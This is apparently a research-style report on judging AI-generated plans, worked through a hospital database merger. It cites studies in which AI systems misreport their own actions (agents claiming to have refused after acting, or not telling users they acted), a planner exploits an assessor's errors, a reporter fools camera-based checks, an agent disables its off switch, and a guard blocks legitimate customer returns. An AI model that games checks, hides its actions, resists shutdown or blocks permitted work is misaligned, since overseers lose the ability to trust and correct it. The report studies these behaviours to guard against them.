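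When its variables were the ones the agent could observe, the causal model predicted the three-step results more accurately than its competitors in all 396 comparisons. Its safety advantage was less certain: on the 10-variable systems, it scored 0.25 and the best competitor 0.31 (lower is safer), a difference that could be due to chance. The advantage was clearer for actions that set two variables at once, which none of the models had seen in training (0.18 against 0.28). On the two larger systems, the scores for single-variable actions were 0.41 and 0.53.

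When the causal model had to learn its own internal variables, it did worse than every competitor, scoring 0.68 and 0.90 on the smaller and larger systems. Its third internal variable, for example, might not correspond to the third observed one, so an action could change the wrong variable in the simulation. For the hospital, this suggests building such a model on the database's actual fields, although patients' reactions have no such ready-made variables.

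Giving the model the true causal links was not enough either. It scored 0.24 and 0.34, because it still had to learn the strength of each effect from noisy data.

Madapathi also withdrew an earlier claim that the method made violations 36 times rarer. The earlier model had learned no causal links, and the test covered only the direct effects of actions. A safety test for a world model therefore needs to include indirect effects, because a model that cannot predict them can otherwise pass. The systems in the study were small and well suited to the method, and the study did not test language models.

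### What a good model still can't predict

A world model can't simulate facts about a system unless someone has supplied them. *False Prophets* (2026) gives the example of a command whose output depends on a computer's network configuration. Similarly, a model can't predict how the hospital's database treats linked notes without being given that information. Hostile input can also cause these models to make wrong predictions.

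Another problem arises when a model reports a single outcome for a random event. Suppose the hospital's messaging service fails on one weekend in 20. A model that reports only the most likely result will always predict that the messages arrive, so it will be right 95% of the time but miss every failure. The manager could ask for a probability, or generate many predictions and count the failures, but the count will be useful only if the model predicts failures about as often as they happen.

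Running times can be just as hard to predict. Suppose the software finds duplicates by comparing every pair of 400,000 records. The 80 billion or so comparisons would take about 22 hours at a million per second and more than nine days at 100,000 per second. A world model can calculate these times, but it can't predict how fast the hospital's server will be on Saturday. A trial with 40,000 records on the same server would need a hundredth of the comparisons. If it took 13 minutes, the full job would take about 22 hours, provided the server was no busier and had enough memory.

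## Choosing plans by their predicted outcomes

So far the hospital's manager has had one merger plan to judge. An AI planner can write a hundred about as easily as one, so the manager could have an assessor score them all and approve the one with the highest score. A plan can score highly because it is good or because the assessor made an error in its favour, and picking the highest score selects for both. So even an assessor whose errors cancel out across all the plans will, on average, overrate the top-scoring plan.

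### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let μ be a plan's true value and V the assessor's estimate, which is right on average for every plan. Let k be the plan with the highest estimate and m the plan that is really best. Then

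Vₖ − μₖ ≥ Vₘ − μₘ

because k's estimate is at least as high as m's and its true value is no higher. Plan m is the same plan whatever the estimates turn out to be, so the right side averages zero. The left side is the approver's disappointment, which must therefore average zero or more.

To see how large the overestimate can get, suppose that *n* plans are all worth exactly 0, and that the assessor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If F(x) is the probability that one estimate falls below x, the probability that all *n* estimates do is F(x)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.5 gives the median of the highest estimate. For ten plans, F(x) is 0.933 and x is 1.50. For a hundred plans, F(x) is 0.993 and x is 2.46. The mean of the highest estimate is slightly higher than the median in both cases.

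| Plans compared | Average of the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

Doing nothing would be just as good as any of these plans. But the manager knows fairly well what doing nothing leads to, so its estimate is unlikely to be much too high, and she would probably approve a worthless plan with an inflated estimate instead.

The curse is weaker when some plans really are better than others. With three plans worth −1, 0 and 1, the best one is chosen 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave the disappointment as 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*. Errors that all the plans share also weaken the curse. If the assessor underestimates Monday's calls by the same amount for every plan, the ranking doesn't change, although every forecast is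 still too low.

### Correcting the winner's score

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes, is to combine each estimate with what the approver expected before the assessment. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, this pulls the estimate towards the average plan, much as reference class forecasting pulls it towards the average of past projects. The share of its distance from the average that the estimate keeps is

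*w* = (variance of true values) / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

When true values and errors vary equally, *w* is one half, so we should expect a plan that scores 3 points above average to turn out 1.5 points above average. When all plans are equally good, as in the table, *w* is zero, and we should expect even a high-scoring plan to turn out average.

If the assessor is equally uncertain about every plan, the correction lowers the winner's score but doesn't change the ranking. Otherwise it can change which plan wins. Suppose true values have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. A conventional merger scores 20 with an error standard deviation of 10, and an unusual one scores 60 with an error standard deviation of 30. The correction multiplies these scores by 1/2 and 1/10, giving 10 and 6, so the conventional plan wins.

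The difficulty is knowing how much true values vary. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that people usually assume too wide a range, so their correction removes only part of the curse. If the manager used a weight of one half for ten plans that were in fact equally good, the winner would still look 0.77 better than it was.

### Can selection explain cost overruns?

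Large building projects usually cost more than planned. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that honest errors can produce this lopsided record, which Flyvbjerg had argued they could not. They took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for places in Sweden's investment plan and treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones. They then added random errors and selected the 100 projects with the highest apparent ratios of benefits to costs. With errors of about 30%, the selected projects cost roughly 15% more than estimated, and their benefits were overestimated by a similar amount. With errors of 50%, both figures rose to around 30%. Average overruns in earlier studies ranged from zero to 50%, so selection alone could produce overruns of a realistic size.

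Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that requiring a higher return increases the average disappointment, even though it selects better projects. In their simulations, choosing by estimates was still far better than choosing at random, even when the estimates were poor. The curse is therefore a reason to distrust the winning plan's score, but not to stop comparing plans.

They claim only that overruns alone can't prove promoters dishonest. One of their results offers a partial test. If errors are random, the overestimate should be largest for the selected projects that turn out worst, because a poor project is selected only if an error makes it look better than it is. Not finding this pattern would count against selection as the main cause, but finding it would be weaker evidence for selection, because promoters of poor projects also have the most reason to exaggerate.

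A better test would be to have independent estimators predict the cost of every candidate project before any are chosen. If selection is the whole explanation, their figures should match the promoters' on average across the full list and be higher only for the winners. If promoters understate costs, the independent figures should be higher across the whole list. This test would not separate lying from sincere optimism, so researchers could also check whether the gap shrinks when the people making the estimates gain nothing from approval.

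The timing of cost overruns fits more than one explanation. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) tracked projects in Sweden's national plans from 2010 to 2022. Estimates rose by an average of 28% when projects moved from early to late planning, but costs rose by only 7% after the final go-ahead. Most projects changed little, while a minority became much more expensive, and the government rarely dropped any of them. Selection would produce this pattern if the real choice came early, but so would promoters keeping their estimates low until a project was safe. Eliasson blames the early commitment itself, which locks in choices based on poor estimates and rewards promoters for low ones.

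### Exploiting the assessor's mistakes

In the optimizer's curse, errors are random and the planner does not look for them. According to the table, going from 100 plans to 10,000 adds only about 1.3 standard deviations to the winner's score. A planner that learns from the assessor's scores can do much more damage, because it can search for the kinds of plan that the assessor gets wrong.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) documented this in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, using a version of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They trained a world model on recorded play and then trained a small controller entirely inside that model. A "temperature" setting determined how much randomness the model added to its predictions.

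| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the model predicted almost perfect survival, but the controller did no better in the real game than random play. In early experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber saw a controller move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting and made fireballs vanish as they began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes such a controller as optimizing against "the quirks of a neural network". The model had learned only from random play, and its predictions were wrong in the situations the controller reached, which were rare in random play.

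The hospital's planner could do something similar without any intent to deceive. Suppose the assessor has learned from old records that messages containing "no action needed" lead to few phone calls. A planner rewarded for low call forecasts would learn to add the phrase to every message, including those telling patients that their scans have been rescheduled. The forecast would improve, but those patients would miss their scans.

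Letting a planner revise rejected plans weakens a check, even without training. If each new version of a harmful plan has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is about 40%. Guards that return an explanation and have the agent try again, such as SafePred, therefore need a limit on attempts, and an approver should ask how many versions came before the one under review.

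### Eliciting latent knowledge

A forecast can also be accurate and still mislead the approver if it covers only what she will see. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with a diamond in a vault full of cameras. An AI model predicts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video is most reassuring. Some sequences tamper with the cameras, so the video may show the diamond in place, as predicted, when it is gone.

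ARC's question is how to make the model report what it knows about the diamond. The argument that this is hard has four steps.

1. To predict the video correctly, the model has to work out what happens to the cameras, so it contains the information that someone tampered with them. This is its latent knowledge.
2. People can train a "reporter", an added component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" But they can supply correct answers only for cases they understand themselves.
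3. At least two kinds of reporter would fit those answers perfectly. A "direct translator" reports what the model knows. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe.
4. The two give different answers only when the video would fool people, and the training data contain no correct answers for those cases. Nothing in the training therefore favours the direct translator.

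One response is to give the people who write the answers more time and better tools. This exposes more kinds of tampering, but the two reporters still can't be told apart on tricks too subtle for these people to notice. Another is to prefer the simpler reporter, in the hope that translating is simpler than simulating a person. That may fail if the model's concepts are very different from ours, because the translation could then be extremely complicated. *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists this case among the hardest.

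A third proposal is to reward varied answers during training, because a direct translator's answers vary more when it distinguishes between situations that look identical on video. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that earns the reward by varying its answers at random. The contest drew 197 proposals, and ARC awarded $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions. When it opened the contest, ARC called the problem unsolved "in the worst case" and said that worst-case situations might or might not arise in practice.

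ARC rejects a method if it can describe any case where the method would fail, so the counterexamples don't show that ordinary training usually produces human simulators. In the later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, ARC looks for ways to distinguish a prediction that the diamond stays from a prediction that it only appears to stay. Friedl and colleagues (2026) defined the problem formally with causal influence diagrams, which map how an agent's decisions, information and goals affect one another.

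A hospital plan can have this flaw even when no thief is involved. Suppose the merger redirects failed-delivery notices to a mailbox that nobody reads. The assessor correctly predicts that Monday's dashboard will show no failed messages, and this reassures the manager. She would learn more by asking the assessor to predict what patients will actually receive, and by planning to phone 50 of them to check, since the merger can't change their answers.

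### Assessors that share the planner's mistakes

An assessor is most useful when it notices what the planner missed, but different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

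Newer evidence supports this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Errors in the answer key would also make models that answered correctly appear to agree on a wrong answer.

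Kim and colleagues also had models mark each other's answers. The markers overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked as correct any wrong answer they would have given themselves. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model adopts another system's wrong answer more readily when that answer resembles the model's own typical errors. Showing the planner's reasoning to a similar assessor could therefore make the assessor more likely to repeat the planner's mistake.

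These agreement rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often an assessor would miss a planner's error. Shared blind spots matter because they leave more flaws in the plan. In an invented example, a planner finds and fixes 90 of the 100 flaws in its first draft. An assessor that also finds 90% of flaws, independently of the planner, would miss one of the remaining ten. If it shares half of the planner's blind spots, it would miss those five and perhaps one other. An assessor similar to the planner is still better than none. In the SEAM tests, models that were asked for a judgement objected to most of the harms they had earlier carried out.

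### Penalties for uncertainty and ensembles

One remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each plan's score:

score = predicted value − λ × uncertainty

where λ sets how cautious to be. If λ is 1, a plan that should save 100 hours of work, give or take 10, beats one that should save 150, give or take 80. The penalty discourages planners from moving into territory the assessor doesn't know, at the cost of rejecting some good new ideas.

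Ha and Schmidhuber's temperature setting has a similar purpose but works by adding noise to the predictions, so that a trick that depends on one exact prediction fails. It raised the score in the real game from 193 to 1,092, but too much noise lowered the score again, and only testing in the real game could show which setting was best. The hospital can't repeat its merger to compare settings. A penalty also doesn't catch plans that the assessor is confidently wrong about, and a planner trained to maximise the penalised score will tend to find them. Ha and Schmidhuber note that earlier methods with uncertainty estimates helped but did not fully solve the problem.

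An ensemble estimates uncertainty by measuring how much several models disagree. If the models share a mistake, they will agree and the penalty for disagreement will be small. Voting has the same weakness. On the Colombian law questions, the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so an approver might learn more from reading the minority's objections than from counting votes.

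### Acting on the most worrying plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a rule that takes such minorities into account. The assessor considers many theories of how the world works, updates their probabilities as data arrive, and judges an action by the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. In an invented example for the hospital, the assessor has three theories about the merger.

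| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of serious harm if true |
|---|---|---|
| Only true duplicates disappear | 70% | 1% |
| Some allergy notes disappear, but staff notice | 25% | 5% |
| Some allergy notes disappear and nobody notices | 5% | 60% |

Averaging over the theories gives a 5% chance of harm. The cautious rule ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory above it. Its estimate is the highest chance of harm that any of these remaining theories predicts. With α = 0.1, the rule drops the third theory and gives 5%. With α = 0.04, it keeps all three and gives 60%.

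If α is less than δ × *p*, the rule guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that the true chance of harm never exceeds the reported one. Here *p* is the probability that the true theory had before any data arrived, and δ is the acceptable risk that the guarantee fails. The guarantee holds because data generated by the true theory rarely make that theory look very unlikely. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ × *p* is at most δ, and the rule keeps the theory as long as its probability stays above that level. If the third theory is true and started at 10%, a δ of 20% requires α to be below 0.02.

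The guarantee assumes that the true theory is on the list, that the assessor can calculate the probabilities exactly, and that someone has defined harm. For a hospital, the first assumption is the least realistic. The guarantee also makes the rule very cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated game with ten options of unknown value, where too large a reward caused an explosion that ended the game. The rule blocked almost everything when α was near zero, and explosions were frequent when α was near one. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging over the theories.

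The diamond problem arises here too, because "the merger harms patients" and "the merger leads to recorded harm" fit past data equally well as long as the records are reliable. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting tampering with the records as a harm, so that the rule can block the first attempt. They leave open how to stop a planner from learning loopholes in the estimated probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a later design that withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far above the odds with no answer. Harm that would happen anyway therefore doesn't count against the answer.

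### Keeping one assessor back

A simpler safeguard is to choose the plan using only one assessor's estimates, then have a second assessor estimate its value. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that if both assessors are right on average and their errors are independent, the second estimate is free of the optimizer's curse. In the example with ten worthless plans, the winner's estimated value would average 1.54 from the first assessor and 0 from the second. The drawback is that the second assessor's knowledge doesn't help to choose the plan.

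Shared mistakes also weaken this safeguard. If the two assessors' errors had a correlation of 0.6, the second would still rate the worthless winning plan at 0.92 on average. The manager should therefore pick a second assessor who differs from the first as much as possible, such as a receptionist who has worked through an earlier merger.

The planner also must not be able to tailor its plan to the second assessor. If the manager passes on that assessor's objections and asks for a new plan, the planner can fit the next version to them. The revised plan may well be better, but the assessor's score for it is no longer independent, so the manager needs a new assessor to judge it.

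## Whether a plan can be undone

Any assessment of the hospital merger may be wrong, so the manager also needs to know what staff could put right afterwards. The manager needs to ask which earlier condition someone would restore, who would do it, how much time or money it would take and how long they would have, because "Can we undo it?" is too vague to answer. For Saturday's deletions, the answer might be "Until the clinics open on Monday, a database administrator can restore every record and linked note from Friday's backup in three hours".

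### What counts as undoing

Suppose the merge deletes a patient's record and her scan appointment with it. People might use "undo" for any of these responses:

- Exact restoration brings back the earlier condition itself. Staff restore the record on Sunday, and she has her scan on Monday as planned.
- Compensation leaves a difference that the people affected accept. She misses the scan, and the hospital pays for a private one the next day.
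- Repeating the goal only achieves what the plan was for. The hospital books another scan for next month, so the calendar is right again, but a tumour may have had an extra month to grow.

People often disagree about what makes up for a harm. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) had people compare plans for recovering from accidents caused by AI agents. Two people rating the same pair of plans agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A manager may therefore accept compensation that her patients would not.

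Under this definition, whether an action can be undone depends on the case. The sender of a message may be able to delete it, but can't make the reader forget it. A correction can still compensate for the message if it arrives before the reader acts.

An agent's edit is harder to undo once a colleague has changed the same file. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, had an agent edit four test files and then simulated a colleague changing a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit brought back the original text every time, but also erased the colleague's work. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the merge left the file for a person to sort out. We usually want the file as it would be now without the agent's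 edit, which is the same baseline used for side effects.

Whether a lost species can be restored depends on whether it still lives elsewhere. After Frederick the Great's campaign against sparrows, Prussia could import more of them, but it could not recover the lost harvests. Once the last population dies, people can only introduce a substitute, such as a related species.

Inaction can be irreversible too. If a software company will help with the merger only until the end of the month, the manager can't get that help by approving the plan next month. She should ask whether she could undo a rejection as well as an approval.

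### The value of waiting

Irreversibility matters most when the approver expects to learn more later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), showed that keeping a choice open has a value of its own in that case. Comparing the average results of acting and not acting leaves this value out.

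In an invented example, a town can build on a wetland now and gain 100. Preserving the wetland will turn out to be worth either 180 or 0, with equal chance, which is 90 on average. If the town had to choose today, it should build. But suppose waiting a year costs 10 and reveals what the wetland is worth. The town can then preserve it in the good case and build in the bad one, so the expected value of waiting is

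0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 130

The information is worth 40, so waiting is the best choice as long as it costs less than that.

The argument for waiting fails if the town would learn nothing that could change its decision. If preserving the wetland could be worth at most 90, the town would build anyway and lose 10 by waiting. The argument can also fail if the town might lose its building permit during the year. If the probability of that is *q*, waiting is worth 130 − 50*q*, which is less than 100 when *q* is above 60%.

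Waiting is also unnecessary if the plan is cheap to undo. If the town could build now, learn the wetland's value, and then restore it completely at a cost of *c*, building now would be worth 140 − *c*/2 on average, ignoring any income in the meantime. That beats waiting if *c* is below 20. For the hospital, a week's delay is worthwhile only if someone uses it to check something that could change the decision, such as whether the backups work.

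### Searching for a way back

Before a plan runs, a planning program can search for a way to undo its actions. In the planning language STRIPS, each action has a list of facts that must be true beforehand, a list it makes true, and a list it makes false. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) studies whether a sequence of other actions, called a "reverse plan", can reverse an action's effects. For example, deleting a record makes "the record is on file" false. Restoring the record from a backup makes that fact true again, but the deletion has a reverse plan only if a backup exists.

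The right reverse plan can depend on the starting state. Switching a lamp off reverses switching it on, unless the lamp was already on, in which case doing nothing restores the earlier state. Under a stricter definition, an action is reversible only if one reverse plan works from every starting state, so switching on a lamp would not count as reversible.

As with successor state axioms, the result depends on how complete and accurate the description is. If the modeller leaves out allergy notes, the search may find a reverse plan that doesn't restore them. The search also doesn't account for cost or authority unless someone writes them in as conditions.

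### Penalising lost possibilities

Learning agents can avoid irreversible changes without a list of things to protect if they lose reward for making states unreachable. The simplest penalty depends only on whether the agent can still get back to a baseline state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that this penalty reaches its maximum after one broken vase, so the agent has no reason to spare the next 99. Their alternative, relative reachability, averages the loss over all states:

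*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*N*) × Σₓ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

Here *s* is the current state, *s*′ is the baseline, *N* is the number of states, and *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*, from 0 (impossible) to 1. The agent receives its task reward minus β × *d*, where β sets the strength of the penalty. It can still take an irreversible action, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, if the reward is large enough.

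How an agent behaves when it is penalized for side effects depends on the baseline its actions are compared with. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because that would change the starting state. An agent compared with what would have happened had it never acted may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt to earn a reward, then put it back to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems. But if the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so it would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

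Relative reachability also gives large losses of different sizes nearly the same penalty. Suppose a room has *n* vases, each either intact or broken, which makes 2ⁿ states. After breaking *k* vases, the agent can reach only 1 in 2ᵏ of those states. If *R* is 1 for every reachable state, the penalty is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The penalty for breaking one vase is 0.5, and the penalty for breaking a hundred is almost 1, only about twice as much. The formula also gives every state the same weight, however much people care about it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from people, and acknowledge that the exact calculation is impractical outside very small simulated worlds.

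Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in what the agent could achieve instead. They give it a set of extra goals. For each goal *i*, *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could collect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The attainable utility penalty is

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

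and the agent's adjusted reward is

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × penalty(*s*, *a*) / Σᵢ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

where *R* is now the task reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two extra goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and an action leaves them worth 10 and 4. The penalty is 6, or 0.3 after dividing by 20. With λ at 0.67, the action costs the agent 0.2 of its reward.

The penalty covers both gains and losses in what an agent can achieve, because an agent that disables its own off switch can achieve more. In simple grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

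This penalty can fail when effects are delayed. In one test, people would switch the agent off after two steps unless it disabled the switch. An agent that did nothing on the first step could still disable the switch on the second, so the penalty for disabling it immediately was only 1 in a one-step comparison. It would have been 250 in a comparison with being switched off. The agent using the one-step comparison disabled the switch. Simulating nine steps ahead solved the problem, but that requires an accurate world model. For the hospital, the simulation would also have to reach the day when a doctor prescribes penicillin.

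*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adds that the method offers no principled way to choose λ for a given safety target. The paper replaces the extra goals with scores from any set of overseers and adjusts λ as failures occur. This suits an agent that acts thousands of times, but not a one-time plan such as merging a hospital's databases.

### Learning from the order of events

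In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) learn reversibility from records of an agent's behaviour. They train a neural network to predict which of two observations, shown in random order, came first. If the network confidently predicts the order, the change between them is probably hard to reverse. For example, the order is easy to predict when a vase is intact in one observation and broken in the other.

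Let φ be the probability that an agent, behaving in a certain way, returns to its earlier state after an action. Let φ̄ be the estimated probability that the earlier state comes after the new one when both appear in the same run. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that

φ̄ ≥ φ/2

If φ̄ is 0.05, the chance of returning is at most 10%. This limit applies only to the recorded behavior, and an agent that tried harder to go back might succeed more often.

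In a test where walking on grass ruins it permanently, an agent that rejected actions with low scores learned to reach its goal without ever damaging the grass. Another agent, which lost reward for irreversible moves, solved all 1,000 levels in a set of Sokoban puzzles, where the player pushes boxes around a warehouse and undoing a single push can take 17 moves.

Habits can make this method's predictions wrong. Suppose the hospital's clerks archive old files and never restore them. A model trained on their logs may classify archiving as irreversible, although anyone could restore a file with one click. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by training on data from agents whose behaviour varies, which is harder to arrange in a hospital.

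*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) counts how often an agent returns to a state within *K* steps. If *K* is 10, an action that takes 17 steps to undo counts as impossible to undo. The method nearly eliminated the worst errors in two simple simulated tasks, but mainly because the simulation put the agent back in its previous state after a bad action, which can't be done in a hospital.

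### Reversibility classes for AI agents' tools

Waghmare and Sufi classify the tools that AI agents use, such as those for editing files or sending messages. Their Reversibility Classes have five levels:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action can compensate at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
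| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4 | Nobody can reverse or compensate for it | Never act without approval |

R1 applies only if someone has saved the complete earlier state, the agent can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Unknown tools go into R4 by default.

The registry covers 536 tools. Of the 203 that change something, it puts 115 in R4. These labels are drafts and depend on judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, only 75 ratings matched the registry and 67 were higher. Some differences depended on whether outsiders might see a change or who could reverse it. Sufi helped write the paper, so the review is not an independent measure of the registry's accuracy. An approver should check the conditions behind a label before relying on it.

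Tests of actual undo commands also found that some work only under conditions that aren't obvious. In Git, which records versions of files, the standard command for undoing a commit (a saved set of changes) normally worked. But when the agent had committed in the middle of merging two versions, the command restored the files and lost Git's record of the unfinished merge. When a colleague had added a later commit, the command removed the colleague's commit from the current version's history and left the agent's in place.

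In one of Waghmare and Sufi's cases, an agent created a table in an SQLite database and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action returned the database to exactly its earlier state, but destroyed the new row. Comparing only the states before the action and after the undo can therefore miss lost work. Waghmare and Sufi chose their cases to probe particular claims, so the cases don't show how often undo commands fail in practice.

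### Blocking actions that have no undo

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses reversibility to decide which actions an agent may take. A person writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed or compensated. Before the agent changes anything, POLAR searches these rules for an inverse sequence and scores each step from 0 (irreversible) to 1 (exactly reversible). The whole sequence gets its lowest step's score, so steps scoring 0.99, 0.86 and 0 give 0. POLAR blocks any action that scores below 0.8.

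Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. With POLAR, average task reward rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, four models gained 0.11–0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. GPT-OSS-120B had the largest loss, 0.24, on the shop tasks, where POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may legitimately have wanted.

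The search for inverses may not explain the gains. In a separate set of airline tests, a version that blocked almost every change gained 0.087 points, slightly more than the full system's 0.080. In addition, the reward measures whether the agent completed the task, not how much harm POLAR prevented.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) considers what happens when a user changes a request while the agent is working. It divides actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that can be compensated for, and those that are irreversible. It proves that when an earlier action conflicts with the new request, compensating for that action always carries some penalty, and if the action is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the request. Both results follow directly from the definitions, so they don't help an assessor decide which class a real action belongs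 to.

Their agent goes back to just before the earliest conflicting action that lacks an exact inverse, undoes or compensates for what followed, and continues from there. In tests with simulated tools, its results averaged 3.07 out of 5 for quality, about the same as starting again (3.17), but it discarded 0.8 completed steps per run instead of 11.4. Both approaches scored lower than an agent that knew about the change from the beginning (3.79).

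### How reversible steps make an irreversible plan

Staff can try to reverse a plan by undoing its steps in the opposite order. This works if every undo restores everything, but real undos are partial and have limits, so it can fail in several ways.

- A later step can remove what an earlier undo needs. Replacing the hospital's old backup with a new one is harmless on Friday, when both contain the same data. After Saturday's deletions, it destroys the only copy of the deleted records.
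- Deadlines can pass. If the system keeps deleted records for 24 hours and staff notice the mistake on Monday, it is too late to restore Saturday's.
- Costs add up. Correcting one appointment might take five minutes, but correcting 6,000 would take 500 hours.
- Harmless steps can combine. Reading a patient's record changes nothing, and opening a web page usually changes nothing either. But an agent that puts the patient's details into the page's address has disclosed them.

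To deal with disclosure, Waghmare and Sufi's software reclassifies as R4 any tool that could send data out once the agent has read data, unless someone has approved the destination. They applied this rule to recorded agent runs, including 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. The rule would have required approval for all 29 of those actions, while a rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have required it for 18. All 11 extra cases came from treating web visits as possible leaks.

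Scoring a plan by its least reversible step can miss such combinations. Zhai and colleagues' "reversibility ratio" is the share of the available tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse, so it doesn't account for how often or in what order a plan uses them. With nine such tools and one for sending messages, the hospital would have a ratio of 0.9, even if the plan sent 6,000 messages. Order matters because an early irreversible action can limit later corrections, as *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out.

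Being able to undo an action also doesn't help if nobody knows it needs undoing. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), agents were more willing to act when an action was reversible, but often did not tell the user they had acted. In one test, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs where they acted. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. The manager should therefore check a log of the agent's actions, because the agent's summary may be wrong.

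### Reversibility does not measure harm

A reversible action can do serious damage. If the merger shuts down the prescribing software for six hours, staff may restore it perfectly, but in the meantime a patient could receive penicillin despite her allergy and have a reaction that may be irreversible. Some irreversible actions are harmless or even desirable. A thank-you email can't be undone but is almost always harmless, and a surgeon who removes a tumour hopes the change is permanent.

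Blocking every irreversible action would stop many good plans, and allowing every reversible action would let some dangerous ones through. The approver therefore needs a separate estimate of how bad each effect would be, including any harm done before someone reverses it. SABench's count of unauthorised changes doesn't provide this estimate.

### Classifying the hospital's plan

The table applies Waghmare and Sufi's classes to the merger, assuming that a database administrator carries it out and has permission to restore backups.

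| Step | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Friday: copy both databases into a new one | R1 | The administrator can delete the copy, provided no outsider has seen it |
| Saturday: delete duplicates | R1 until Monday, then R3 | A complete, tested backup can restore the records and their notes; without one, the class is R4 |
| Sunday: send new appointments | R4 | Patients will have read the messages and may have changed their plans |

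If an AI agent carries out the plan without permission to restore backups, Saturday's deletions are R3 from the start, because the agent would need a person to reverse them. The class changes on Monday because staff start adding notes to the merged database and giving empty slots to people on the waiting list. Restoring Friday's backup would then erase those notes and cancel those appointments, so someone would have to combine the old and new data by hand.

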